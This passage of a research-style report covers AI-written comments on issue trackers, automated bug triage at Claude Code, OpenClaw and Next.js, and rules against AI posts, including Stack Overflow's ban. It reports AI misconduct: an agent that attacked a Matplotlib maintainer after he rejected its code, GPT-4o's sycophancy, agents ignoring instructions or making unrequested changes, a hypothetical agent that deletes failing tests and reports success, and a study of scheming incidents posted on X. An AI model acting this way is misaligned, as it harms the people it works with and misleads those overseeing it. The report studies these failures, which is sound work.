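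The startup Archestra offered $900 to anyone who would add support for a feature called MCP Apps to its software. The issue attracted developers with serious plans, and then AI accounts that posted pointless "implementation plans" and, in some cases, attacked the maintainers. It grew to 253 comments, according to Iskhakov (2026), in *Let's talk about AI slop*. That total includes the real developers' comments, and Iskhakov, Archestra's chief technology officer, doesn't say how many came from bots.

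AI accounts then spread to the rest of Archestra's tracker. Another request, for support of the AI provider x.ai, drew 27 proposed code changes, and most of the people who sent them had not tried to test their work. One employee had to spend half a day every week removing the junk. Both issues were feature requests and the first carried a cash prize, so they are weak evidence about threads under failure reports, where nobody earns anything by replying. But they show how quickly generated comments can crowd out useful ones. Every comment sent a notification to every team member who followed the project, and the maintainers began to lose track of the people who were doing the work.

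Replies can also create false agreement. MCP Gateway is a project that manages connections between AI agents and their tools. *The Web of Slop*, by a maintainer of the project, describes two comments posted there within days of each other by accounts with no history in the project. Both praised the project's approach, identified a gap, recommended the commenter's own product to fill it and ended with a neat summary. One of the accounts had posted similar comments on crewAI, autogen and OpenAI's kit for building agents. The trackers for those projects also receive reports of agent failures.

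On a related project, one account proposed a technical standard and listed four implementations as independent. The same person had written three of them, under two company names. The fourth belonged to another account, which endorsed the proposal within hours. The maintainer recognised the pattern only by looking up what else the accounts had posted. Anyone reading only that thread would have thought two experts had independently reached the same conclusion. The same method could make a wrong explanation of an agent's failure look well supported, although *The Web of Slop* describes product promotion, not a case of this kind.

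Sometimes an agent's reply to a maintainer is itself the incident. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's submission because the project doesn't accept work from AI agents. According to Axios, the agent then published a blog post that attacked him and blamed the rejection on "ego and insecurity". The agent posted an apology the next day.

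The evidence about X is thinner. Tumbleson writes that real messages on X are a thing of the past. He found about 100 accounts in two months of filtered private messages, and he gets automated replies within moments of posting. But that is one person's inbox, and his examples, such as cryptocurrency tips and requests to check his messages, are stock phrases that don't require a language model. We can't work out the share of genuine replies from personal impressions like this, because nobody has counted them.

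There appears to be no published count of AI-written replies in threads about agent incidents. The closest figures cover maintainers' replies in the 101 projects and comments on Reddit, but neither measures ordinary users' replies in such threads. To count AI-written replies properly, a researcher would have to save each thread soon after people post in it and check it again later, because spammers edit their comments and maintainers delete them.

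## How agent makers sort and use what users tell them

The companies that make coding agents get far more reports than curl or Pi, and they use AI to sort them. Anthropic's public tracker for Claude Code received about 2,000 issues a week in early 2026. Sorting them by hand would take four people working full time at five minutes per issue, or 25 people at half an hour per issue.

### Claude Code's tracker in March 2026

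The GitHub user azkore published a detailed account of how Anthropic sorted these issues, dated 14 March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it. The user asked the questions and Claude did the research, so the account is itself an AI-written post about an AI agent. According to Claude, the tracker worked like this:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for similar issues and, if it found any, listed them in a comment.
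2. Claude Opus 4.6 added labels such as "bug", "needs-repro" or "invalid". Its instructions told it not to comment.
3. If Sonnet had listed possible duplicates, a script closed the issue three days later, unless the author had given the comment a thumbs-down.
4. Another script marked issues as stale after 14 days without activity and closed them 14 days after that.
5. Seven days after an issue closed, a script locked it so that nobody could add a comment.

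A copy of the repository's scripts from May 2026 confirms part of this. As Claude had described, Anthropic set waiting periods of three days for "invalid" issues, seven for those that lacked information or steps to reproduce the problem, and 14 for stale ones. The settings have no entry for duplicates, though Anthropic's notes on its code changes mention a workflow for them. Only Claude's account supports the three-day closure and the locking. Another project's duplicate bot, whose instructions appear on the website Glama, announces a three-day closure in similar words, which makes that part believable. Anthropic may have changed the rules since May.

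Anthropic's closing script skips issues with ten or more thumbs-up and issues where a person has commented since the label appeared. It also doesn't mark an issue as stale if an employee has taken it on.

Anthropic added the exemption for comments in about February 2026, because the script had been closing issues even when users replied to its warning. The same change extended the protection for popular feature requests to popular bug reports. The script treats every account as a person unless it is registered as a bot, so an AI-written reply from an ordinary account would keep an issue open.

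Claude estimated that bots made 49–71% of the tracker's 26,792 closures. The lower figure counts closed issues labeled "duplicate" (10,069) or "stale" (3,147). The upper figure adds those labeled "autoclose" (5,502) or "invalid" (918) and subtracts about 604 issues that had more than one of these labels. GitHub records who closed each issue, but Claude didn't check every record because GitHub limits automated requests. The true share could be below 49%, because that figure includes any reports that users closed themselves after agreeing they were duplicates.

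There is a good case for closing issues automatically at this volume. If those issues had all stayed open, the tracker would have had 19,000 to 25,000 open issues in March instead of about 6,000, and a serious new bug would have been harder to find. But the public instructions for Claude Code's bots didn't include flagging serious bugs for a person, though Anthropic may do that internally.

When the closing script shuts a stale issue, it records the reason as "not planned", which researchers who mine this tracker could easily mistake for a maintainer's decision. An unanswered report of a deleted folder would get the same label after four weeks.

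### How one bug can fill many threads

Suppose a user reports a bug, and the duplicate bot finds a similar report of the same unfixed bug. A script closes the new report after three days, and another locks it a week later. The user still has the bug but can't comment on the locked report, so they file another. The bot matches that one to the locked report, and the scripts close and lock it too. In its closing message for stale issues, Anthropic also tells users to open a new issue if the problem is still relevant.

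Claude's main example is a bug that made the names of saved sessions disappear. The /rename command writes the new name into the session's log file, but the session list reads it only from the last 16 to 64 KB of that file. After a few more exchanges, the name is too far from the end to be read, so it disappears from the list.

Claude found at least 12 issues about this and related problems, the earliest from 8 January. By 14 March, four had been closed as duplicates, one as stale and two without a stated reason. The other five were still open. Users had traced the cause and proposed fixes. No known Anthropic employee had replied in any of the 12 threads, although one had promised in a broader thread, which had 45 thumbs-up, to pass on the reports.

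The 12 threads probably describe several defects. One user listed three causes, and some threads are about sessions that went missing altogether. Claude also didn't show that anyone filed a new report because a bot had locked the old one. Reports of related bugs were scattered over many threads, but the example doesn't show how much of this the bots caused.

Splitting a bug across threads also weakens the exemption for popular issues. The closing script skips an issue with 48 votes, but if those votes are spread evenly over 12 issues, each has only four and the script can close them all.

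A researcher who counts every thread will overestimate the number of defects, but dropping every issue labeled "duplicate" could remove separate incidents. Some users have tried to regroup the reports themselves. In May 2026, yurukusa (2026) grouped 195 reports from about two weeks into one cluster about Claude Cowork's sandbox and the desktop app's remote control.

Searching for duplicates before a user files a report avoids some of these problems. GitHub began testing this in June 2026. While a user fills in the form, GitHub shows up to three similar issues, and the user decides whether to continue, according to GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026).

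Anthropic hasn't published how often its duplicate bot is wrong. The developers of Zed, a code editor, wrote a script to measure this for their own bot, as described in *Add duplicate bot effectiveness tracking (w/github project)*.

### What OpenClaw and Next.js check before closing a report

Other projects ask for more evidence before they close an issue.

| Project | Evidence needed to close an issue | Who decides |
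|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | A similar issue, a label such as "invalid", or a period without activity | Bots |
| OpenClaw, late 2026 | One of a fixed list of reasons, with evidence | A model proposes and a program rechecks |
| Next.js, August 2026 | A search of past fixes and, where needed, an attempt to reproduce the bug | A maintainer who reads an agent's findings |

OpenClaw, the agent that some people use to send bug reports to other projects, has its own review bot, ClawSweeper. In one day the bot closed about 4,000 of the roughly 5,000 issues in the backlog, according to Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day*. That number is plausible because up to 50 copies of Codex worked at once and spent at most ten minutes on each item, so 4,000 reviews would take about 13 hours at most.

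Even then, ClawSweeper needed a specific reason to close an issue. For example, the current code might already contain the requested feature, the bug might no longer occur, or another issue might cover it. The bot could also close issues more than 60 days old that had too little information to verify. Machine Heart doesn't report how many of the 4,000 closures were wrong.

OpenClaw's *clawsweeper*, a late-2026 description of the bot, lists further safeguards. The model that reviews an issue has no permission to close it. A separate program closes it after checking that nothing has changed since the review. An old issue with little information stays open if a person has commented in the past 60 days, and any issue stays open while a proposed code fix for it is pending.

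ClawSweeper can close an issue as soon as the fix is in OpenClaw's main code, even if no release contains it yet. Users may still run into the bug for some time, so the closing date doesn't show when the failures stopped.

Next.js, a framework for building websites, gets only about 36 reports a week. Its maintainers first tried closing issues that were inactive for two years, and later shortened the limit to 18 months. Hernanz (2026) writes in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* that this closed some reports they should have kept, because an old issue can still describe a real bug. Claude Code's bots waited four weeks before closing inactive issues.

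In August 2026 the Next.js team gave its backlog of 2,244 issues to an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. For each issue, the agent started a clean test machine, read the discussion and searched for later fixes. When necessary, it tried to reproduce the bug on the reported version, the latest release and a preview of the next one. It then looked for evidence against its own conclusion. Failing to reproduce a bug wasn't enough for the agent to recommend closing the issue. Investigations took 30 minutes on average.

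By 4 September the project had closed 1,462 issues, including some that weren't part of this review. Of these, 37% described bugs that were already fixed, 19% were duplicates and 16% described expected behaviour. Only 6% were closed because the bug no longer occurred.

Users had 14 days to get a closed issue reopened by explaining why it still mattered, and by 4 September only three of the 1,462 had been reopened. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right. This is weak evidence, because many of the people who filed the old reports may no longer be following them, and some of the issues had been closed for less than 14 days. The team now also lets two agents close up to 25 issues a week without a maintainer if both agents agree.

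Investigating 2,000 issues a week this thoroughly would take Claude Code's team about 1,000 hours of agent time, or six agents running continuously. Anthropic could afford that, but maintainers would still have to read the results. The agents would also have trouble with reports about Claude Code's behaviour, which is harder to reproduce than an ordinary bug.

### Faults that users noticed before the laboratories found them

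Some complaints don't describe a particular bug. In March and April 2026, for example, many users felt that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Effect on users | Why tests missed it |
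|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code felt less intelligent | Tests showed only a slight loss on most tasks |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
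| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Code quality fell | Weeks of tests found nothing, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad decline. Someone who read only the public posts could reasonably have blamed the model itself. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm it.

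Anthropic credited users who ran Claude Code's /feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" with making this possible. A post that says only that Claude has got worse gives engineers nothing to test.

Users' explanations were less reliable than their observations. When people began hitting their usage limits unusually fast, a Reddit user took Claude Code apart and blamed two bugs, according to deepakness in *Claude Code is hitting limits fast*. At least one involved the cache, which saves the model from processing the same text again. Anthropic later blamed the cache too, but believed the cause was the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, so the user had apparently found a different fault in the right area.

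Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log from its status page, describes two bugs that made some answers worse. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025. The other affected Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic opened the incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate both bugs. Anthropic didn't explain in the log why its own tests had missed them.

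According to Tibo, one of the small faults OpenAI found when it investigated Codex in October 2025 made answers switch language mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean. Engineers traced this to a bug in how Codex selected its next words, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users will notice an answer that switches to Korean, even though a problem that rare hardly changes an average.

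Before the investigation, some of OpenAI's staff had been using a different setup from customers. OpenAI moved all its staff to the public setup, and Anthropic promised in April 2026 that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. In May 2026 OpenAI acknowledged two more bugs that had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex for about 48 hours, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026).

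These accounts can't show how often users' complaints are correct, because companies have more reason to publish an explanation when they have found a fault than when they have found nothing. None of the companies says how many of the complaints were AI-written.

### When ratings mislead

User feedback can also cause a fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had identified the problem through early monitoring, which included user feedback, and it withdrew the update the next day.

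OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing. The update did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

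The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that these and other changes had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may give a thumbs-up just because they liked being told they were right.

Ratings of agents could have the same weakness. A user might give a thumbs-up to an agent that says all the tests passed, then find out the next day that it had deleted the failing ones.

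### What Meta learned from ratings and full session records

A user's rating is more useful when researchers can see what the agent did before it was rated. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that thousands of developers use inside Meta. Developers could mark the agent's work with "Like" or "Dislike", and the researchers could read the full session record, including the user's messages and the agent's reasoning, commands and results.

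The researchers read hundreds of disliked sessions and worked out what had gone wrong. They then gave a language model examples of real complaints and had it look for the same problems in about 42,800 randomly chosen sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. It found at least one problem in 29.2% of them.

| Problem | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Kept using tools incorrectly | 14.0% |
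| Made changes nobody had asked for | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

Public posts can't provide such a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a post. They are also poor for comparing models, since a popular model will attract more complaints. Nanda and colleagues could compare rates directly because they had the session records. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of sessions against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

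Meta also used the records to test Wink, a program that watches the agent and sends it a correction when it seems to go wrong. Meta switched Wink on for half of the traffic for 15 days. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, and developers had to step in 4.2% less often. These improvements are too small to detect by reading a forum.

The 29.2% includes minor problems as well as serious ones. An agent that reformats a file nobody mentioned and one that deletes the file would both count as making unrequested changes. The figure also depends on the language model that did the sorting. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of its flags to be correct. If one in five flagged sessions was fine, the share would fall to about 23%. Counting problems the model missed would raise the share, but they don't report how many there were.

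The list of problems came from sessions users disliked, so it probably leaves out failures they didn't notice at the time. A developer who finds a missing folder a week later may never go back to rate the session. The results also come from one company's staff using its internal tools, and Nanda and colleagues caution that the results may not apply elsewhere.

OpenAI could use the same method to find out how rare Codex's home-folder deletions of July 2026 were. If it keeps records of enough sessions, it could search them for such deletions and publish a rate.

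## What rules against AI-written posts do: evidence from bans and limits

Some sites ban AI-written posts, and researchers have studied Stack Overflow's ban most closely. It covers programming questions and answers, not reports of agent failures, but a forum for agent users that wanted a similar ban would also have to choose between strict enforcement that removes some posts people wrote themselves and lax enforcement that leaves wrong answers up.

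### Stack Overflow's ban

OpenAI released ChatGPT on Wednesday 30 November 2022. By the following Monday, Stack Overflow's moderators, volunteers elected by the site's users, had banned posts written with it. They called the ban temporary because only the moderators who were available that weekend had agreed to it.

Stack Overflow's *Policy* is based on concerns about workload as much as accuracy. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked right, and anyone could produce them quickly. Users posted thousands of them, and often only an expert reading carefully could tell that an answer was bad. The moderators therefore decided to act against users instead of individual posts, and to punish people for posting AI-written text even if the text was otherwise acceptable. The AI Incident Database lists the posting of thousands of incorrect ChatGPT answers as a separate incident and files Stack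 Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022) under it.

Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow and more than 170 similar sites, at first let each site set its own rule. On 29 May 2023, it privately told moderators to stop suspending users for AI-written posts. Under the private text, which Stack Exchange (2023) published two months later, moderators could accept only an admission by the author as evidence, not detector results or their own intuition. Obvious leftovers from copying, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reported that the public version, which appeared a day after the private one, was milder and called for a "very strict standard of evidence".

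Moderators went on strike in early June. In an open letter quoted by DevClass, they wrote that the new policy in effect allowed nearly all AI-generated answers. Unreviewed posts and spam piled up, especially on the larger sites. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,070 messages about the strike and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. It concludes that the AI policy triggered the strike, but that moderators had for years resented the company's habit of making decisions without them. One former moderator thought the same dispute would not have caused a strike in 2015. The strike is therefore a poor measure of how much damage AI-written answers were doing.

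Stack Exchange withdrew its policy in August 2023 and apologised to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism. Under the interim policy, moderators could act on a post that showed one strong sign of AI authorship or several weak ones, and had to be able to name the signs if the company asked. The strike ended on 7 August.

The list of signs is secret at the moderators' request, because publishing it would help people avoid detection. Researchers therefore can't tell which kinds of AI-written posts moderators remove and which remain in the data.

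The ban was still in force in July 2026, even though the company had since added its own chatbot, AI Assist, to the site. It covers everything users post except their profiles, and it forbids using a model to reword an answer as well as to write one.

### Wrongful suspensions and unchecked errors

The company's main worry was that moderators were suspending innocent people. It had run two detectors on posts from before ChatGPT, and they wrongly flagged about a third of the posts. It also compared suspensions for AI use with how much people in each country used the sites. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their participation would predict, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times as many, users in India 1.75 times as many and users in the United States only 0.6 times as many. The company blamed the detectors' bias against people who write English as a second language.

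A commenter on the policy pointed out that this assumes people in every country use ChatGPT equally often. People who find English difficult also have more reason to ask ChatGPT for help, so the country figures can't show how many suspensions were mistakes. Because the ban covers rewording, a user who worked out a correct answer and had ChatGPT fix the grammar still broke the rule.

In June 2023 Philippe, the company's head of community, published more figures in *GPT on the platform*. Among people who had posted at least three answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4% to 6.6% after moderators gained permission to suspend users for a first AI offence.

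The company used saved drafts to estimate how many answers were really AI-written. The site saves a draft a few seconds after someone stops typing, so an answer pasted in whole leaves fewer drafts than one typed on the site. The estimate was about 700 AI-written answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of all answers, and fell to 70–100 a week by June.

Philippe argued that there were too few AI-written answers to justify so many suspensions. If the 110 users suspended each week had posted three AI-written answers each, there should have been at least 330 a week. But a person who posts three answers may have used ChatGPT for only one, which would lower the minimum to 110 a week, barely above the company's own estimate. The draft method also misses people who paste in an answer and then edit it on the site. The figures are a reason to suspect that some suspensions were wrong, but they don't show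 that most were.

Philippe acknowledged that the company couldn't list any definite mistakes by moderators, because it had no reliable way to tell who had written a post. When suspended users appealed, staff often couldn't verify the moderators' reasons, which almost never happened with other kinds of suspension. This is a serious fairness problem, though some of those suspensions may still have been correct.

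The moderators worried more about wrong answers that nobody had checked. The company proposed judging posts by their quality instead and suspending people who kept posting bad ones. But the volunteers had banned AI-written posts because they had no time to judge quality. The user ggorlen commented that "moderation accuracy abruptly became more valuable than content accuracy".

Nobody measured how much harm wrongful suspensions or wrong answers caused. A wrongly suspended user knows about the suspension and can appeal, whereas someone who follows a wrong answer may never find out why the fix failed. But people who posted three or more answers a week used to write about half of the site's answers, and the number of such people had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. If suspensions drove even some of them away, the site also lost many correct answers.

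### How posting changed after the ban

Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, in *Unraveling the Impact*, a study in the journal *Information Systems Research*, compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community where people ask similar questions. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (change on Stack Overflow) − (change on AskProgramming)

For example, if answers on Stack Overflow grew by 10 words on average after the ban and answers on AskProgramming grew by 4, the estimated effect of the ban would be 6 words. Subtracting the Reddit change removes the effect of anything that influenced both sites equally. The method works only if answers on the two sites would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

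By this comparison, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone after the ban, and they received more upvotes. The language of the questions didn't noticeably change. Users posted fewer questions and answers, and a further analysis suggests that the number of first-time contributors also fell.

The fall in posts is hard to attribute to the ban, because ChatGPT had come out only five days earlier. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to it, according to HUN-REN KRTK's *The impact of large language models on knowledge sharing* (2024). Many people evidently took their questions to ChatGPT instead.

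Comparing Stack Overflow with Reddit separates the ban's effect from ChatGPT's only if Reddit lost questions to ChatGPT at the same rate. It probably didn't, since Ibrahim and Zaki found that requests for information on Reddit did not decline after ChatGPT's release. Some of the decline attributed to the ban may therefore be posts that Stack Overflow lost to ChatGPT. The count of first-time contributors is also hard to interpret because, around the same time, Stack Overflow increased the wait between new users' first posts from three minutes to 30.

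In one of two further checks, Borwankar and colleagues used Italy's temporary nationwide block of ChatGPT in spring 2023, when people also suddenly had less access to AI, but at a different time and for a different reason. The block is a useful check on how people write without ChatGPT. It is a weaker check on the fall in posts, because Stack Overflow users could still take their questions to ChatGPT after the site's ban, while Italians could not easily do so during the block.

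They also ran an experiment in which 440 participants responded to a described scenario. When a site restricted AI-written text, contributors made more effort to show what they knew. This could explain why answers became longer and more complex. But chatbot answers also tend to be long and positive, so some of the change could come from AI-written answers that moderators missed. People may also behave differently when they answer real questions than when they respond to a scenario.

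Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, studied bans across the whole Stack Exchange network. Communities with a ban received more questions, but a smaller share of those questions got a satisfactory answer within the expected time. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. If bans made little difference to the number of questions in technical communities, ChatGPT is a more likely cause of Stack Overflow's decline than the ban.

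### Why upvotes don't measure accuracy

Borwankar and colleagues interpret the extra upvotes as a sign that users thought the answers were better, but the users may have been wrong. The programmers in the experiment by Kabir and colleagues often failed to notice that answers were incorrect, and most people who vote on an answer probably check it less carefully than those programmers did. The votes for Reddit comments flagged as AI-written also suggest that voters like fluent text whoever wrote it.

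The average number of votes per answer can also rise when the answers themselves haven't changed. Suppose readers cast 1,000 upvotes a week on 500 answers, an average of two each. If the number of answers falls to 400 and readers still cast 1,000 upvotes, the average rises to 2.5. It also rises if moderators delete mostly answers that had few votes.

To find out whether the ban made answers more accurate, experts would have to test random samples of answers from before and after it, without seeing the dates. The later sample should include answers that moderators deleted, so the experts could also see how many correct ones the ban removed.

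Votes are even less useful on a thread about a folder an agent deleted. Other users can test a suggested line of code by running it, but they can't test an explanation of what an agent did on someone else's computer. They may upvote the explanation that matches what they already think of the company.

### Rules based on authorship, disclosure, standing or evidence

A site can make rules about who wrote the text, whether the poster discloses using AI, how well the project knows the account, or what evidence the post contains. Each kind of rule affects honest reporters differently.

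| Basis of the rule | Example | First-time reporter | Non-native writer | True report drafted with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Hacker News | Can post | Can't use AI to edit, and may look like AI anyway | Banned |
| Disclosure | curl's former question about AI use | Can post | Has to mention any help from AI | Allowed, but may arouse suspicion |
| Account standing | Pi | Closed until a maintainer steps in | Treated like anyone else | Depends on the account |
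| Evidence | A required log or reproducer | Can post with the evidence | Can post with the evidence | Allowed with the evidence |

Hacker News added a rule to its guidelines in March 2026: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." Generated comments had never been allowed, according to dang, a moderator. But in 2025 he was reluctant to put this in the guidelines, partly because AI use was changing quickly and partly because users were handling the problem well themselves.

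The ban on editing makes the rule simpler, since nobody has to decide how much help is too much. But it excludes people who ask a model to translate their comments. Moderators can rarely prove that a comment is AI-written, so the rule depends mostly on people choosing to follow it. It therefore burdens honest users with poor English more than people who paste in generated text and deny it.

The Reddit community r/opensource went further in October 2026. Its moderators barred projects that use AI, are made by AI or are intended for AI. According to Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, they also told people who don't speak English to find another community, because they couldn't tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. Another moderator publicly disagreed with the language rule.

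The new rules also require a project to be at least a year old and have roughly three contributors, and the poster's Reddit account must be at least as old. One user had maintained a package for nine years without AI, but it no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed to it. People who ask for an exception after trying to post receive a permanent ban. r/opensource is mainly a place to share projects, but a similar rule on a support forum would exclude many people who came to report their first failure.

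Disclosure rules allow AI-written posts if the author says they used AI. Some Stack Exchange sites accept these posts if users credit the tool, but Stack Overflow bans them even with credit. As curl found, people soon stop disclosing AI use if it makes others take them less seriously. A disclosure rule would be more useful if maintainers promised not to hold AI use against anyone who disclosed it. Researchers would then also get better data on how many reports are AI-written.

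### What Pi's automatic closures show

The issue tracker for the coding agent Pi automatically closes every issue and pull request from anyone the maintainers haven't approved. Maintainers can then reopen the submission or approve the person who sent it.

Over 90 days in spring 2026, Ronacher counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from people outside the company that owns Pi. The tracker automatically closed 2,504 of them, or 80%. Maintainers reopened 17% of those, about 426. They also fixed some issues without reopening them, and including issues tied to a code change raises the share to 26%, or about 651. Ronacher doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to everything the tracker closed or only to the 1,790 closed issues, in which case the numbers are about 304 and 465.

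Code did worse. Of the 714 pull requests that the tracker closed, maintainers eventually merged 60, or 8%.

So maintainers found a use for about a quarter of the tracker's closed issues. A researcher who treated every closed issue as rejected would miss hundreds of useful reports. The remaining three quarters weren't necessarily false, since the maintainers may have judged a real problem too small to fix, or the report may have lacked the details they needed.

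These figures don't show whether the rule is good at stopping AI-written posts, because Ronacher doesn't say how many of the 2,504 were AI-written. The rule automatically closes submissions from new users, whether a person typed every word or an OpenClaw agent wrote them, and it lets approved contributors file as many AI-written issues as they like. It also saves less work than it seems to, because somebody still has to look through about 28 closed submissions a day to find the useful quarter.

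An automatic closure is discouraging for someone whose agent has just deleted their files. They may not realize that a maintainer could still read the report, and may give up or post on X instead, where nobody asks for the version or the log.

### GitHub's controls and the request to block Copilot

GitHub lets maintainers set milder limits based on who is posting. For up to six months at a time, they can restrict new issues and comments to accounts that aren't brand new, to people who have already contributed code, or to the project's collaborators. Since February 2026, they can also turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators.

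Restricting issues to past code contributors might suit a small library whose users are mostly programmers. On a coding agent's tracker, it would shut out almost everyone who could report that the agent deleted a folder, because most users have never contributed code to the agent.

GitHub also offers an AI assistant, Copilot, that can draft issues. In May 2025, soon after GitHub announced this feature, the developer Andi McClure asked for a setting to let maintainers block Copilot-written issues and pull requests from their projects. Many other users supported the request.

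Such a setting would have an advantage over other authorship rules because GitHub knows when someone uses its own tool. GitHub wouldn't have to guess from the writing style, so it would rarely block text that a person wrote. But the setting couldn't recognise text pasted in from ChatGPT or Claude, so people could get around it by switching chatbots. It would also block clear reports that Copilot wrote from a user's accurate notes.

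A label would avoid that last problem. If GitHub marked issues drafted with Copilot, maintainers could decide how to treat them, and researchers could compare how often marked and unmarked reports turn out to be valid. The comparison would be imperfect because the unmarked group would include text from other chatbots.

### Asking for evidence

Maintainers can also ignore authorship and ask for something they can check. Curl's request for a reproducer and Ronacher's short list of facts are examples, although Pi's maintainers don't automatically reject issues that lack those facts.

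This is the fairest of the four approaches to non-native writers, since a command or an error message is the same whatever language the user speaks. It also allows true reports drafted with AI. The data from the 101 projects give it some support, because using AI to test a bug mattered much more there than using it to write the text.

But strictly requiring a reproducer would exclude many agent failures, because they may not happen again and few people will risk their files a second time to find out. In these cases, a forum could ask for the session log, the agent's version, the model and the permission settings instead. First-time reporters would need instructions for finding the log and removing passwords and private file names before posting it.

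People can fake logs too. One report sent to curl included invented debugger output. An agent's maker can often check a log, because it may have its own record of the session. If a Codex user posts a log publicly and also sends the conversation through the /feedback command, OpenAI's engineers can compare the two.

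## Studies that learn about agent failures from public reports

Researchers who study agent failures through public posts have to decide which posts to believe. Four studies from 2026 relied on such posts. An April study of scheming by Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected posts from X. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas) and *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan) used GitHub issues, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues) analysed Reddit posts. None of the four tested whether a model had written the posts, and only Yan recorded whether posters mentioned using AI.

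| Study | Source | Posts collected | Picked out by software | Final sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | X, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 | 183,420 | 698 incidents |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | GitHub issues for 13 AI models and coding tools | 16,586 | 789 | 547 failures |
| Mittal and colleagues | Eight Reddit communities, January 2025 to June 2026 | 163,487 | 4,367 | 6,623 descriptions of failures |
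| Yan | GitHub issues for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, January 2025 to September 2026 | 1,161 | 608 | 30 episodes |

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI, had an image or a link to a shared chat, and contained either a word connected with scheming or an expression of alarm. Their list of more than 1,000 keywords included "delete" and "without permission", but also "holy crap", "skynet" and several emoji. Such a broad search finds mostly irrelevant posts, and a cheap language model discarded 94.6% of the results even though it was instructed to keep borderline ones.

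Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining 183,420 posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A post without a screenshot or chat link was supposed to get 0. A score of 4 meant the behaviour was unusual but could still plausibly have an innocent explanation. A score of 5 required clear evidence, and scheming or something like it had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The behaviour could still be minor, and the post's credibility could be in some doubt. For a score of 7, the post alone had to be enough to worry a sceptical expert. The researchers told Claude to choose the lower score when in doubt.

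Only 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Requiring a score of at least 6 would have left 182 incidents.

The only case that scored 8 was one in which an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post after he rejected its code. This case is unusually easy to check because Shambaugh wrote about it himself and the agent's owner later published its instructions.

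The main finding is that incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI misbehaviour can't explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't know how many tasks agents carried out in those months, so they can't say whether agents schemed more often per task. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the period, and many more people may have been running agents. Users may also have started to post better evidence, which would raise the scores even if agents behaved as before.

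Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse. The researchers add that ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, could explain several of the more damaging cases.

### What 52 test posts can show

To test the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts using the same scale. The researchers averaged the two scores, and the experts discussed any post on which they differed by more than two points. Nine language models then each scored the same posts three times. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

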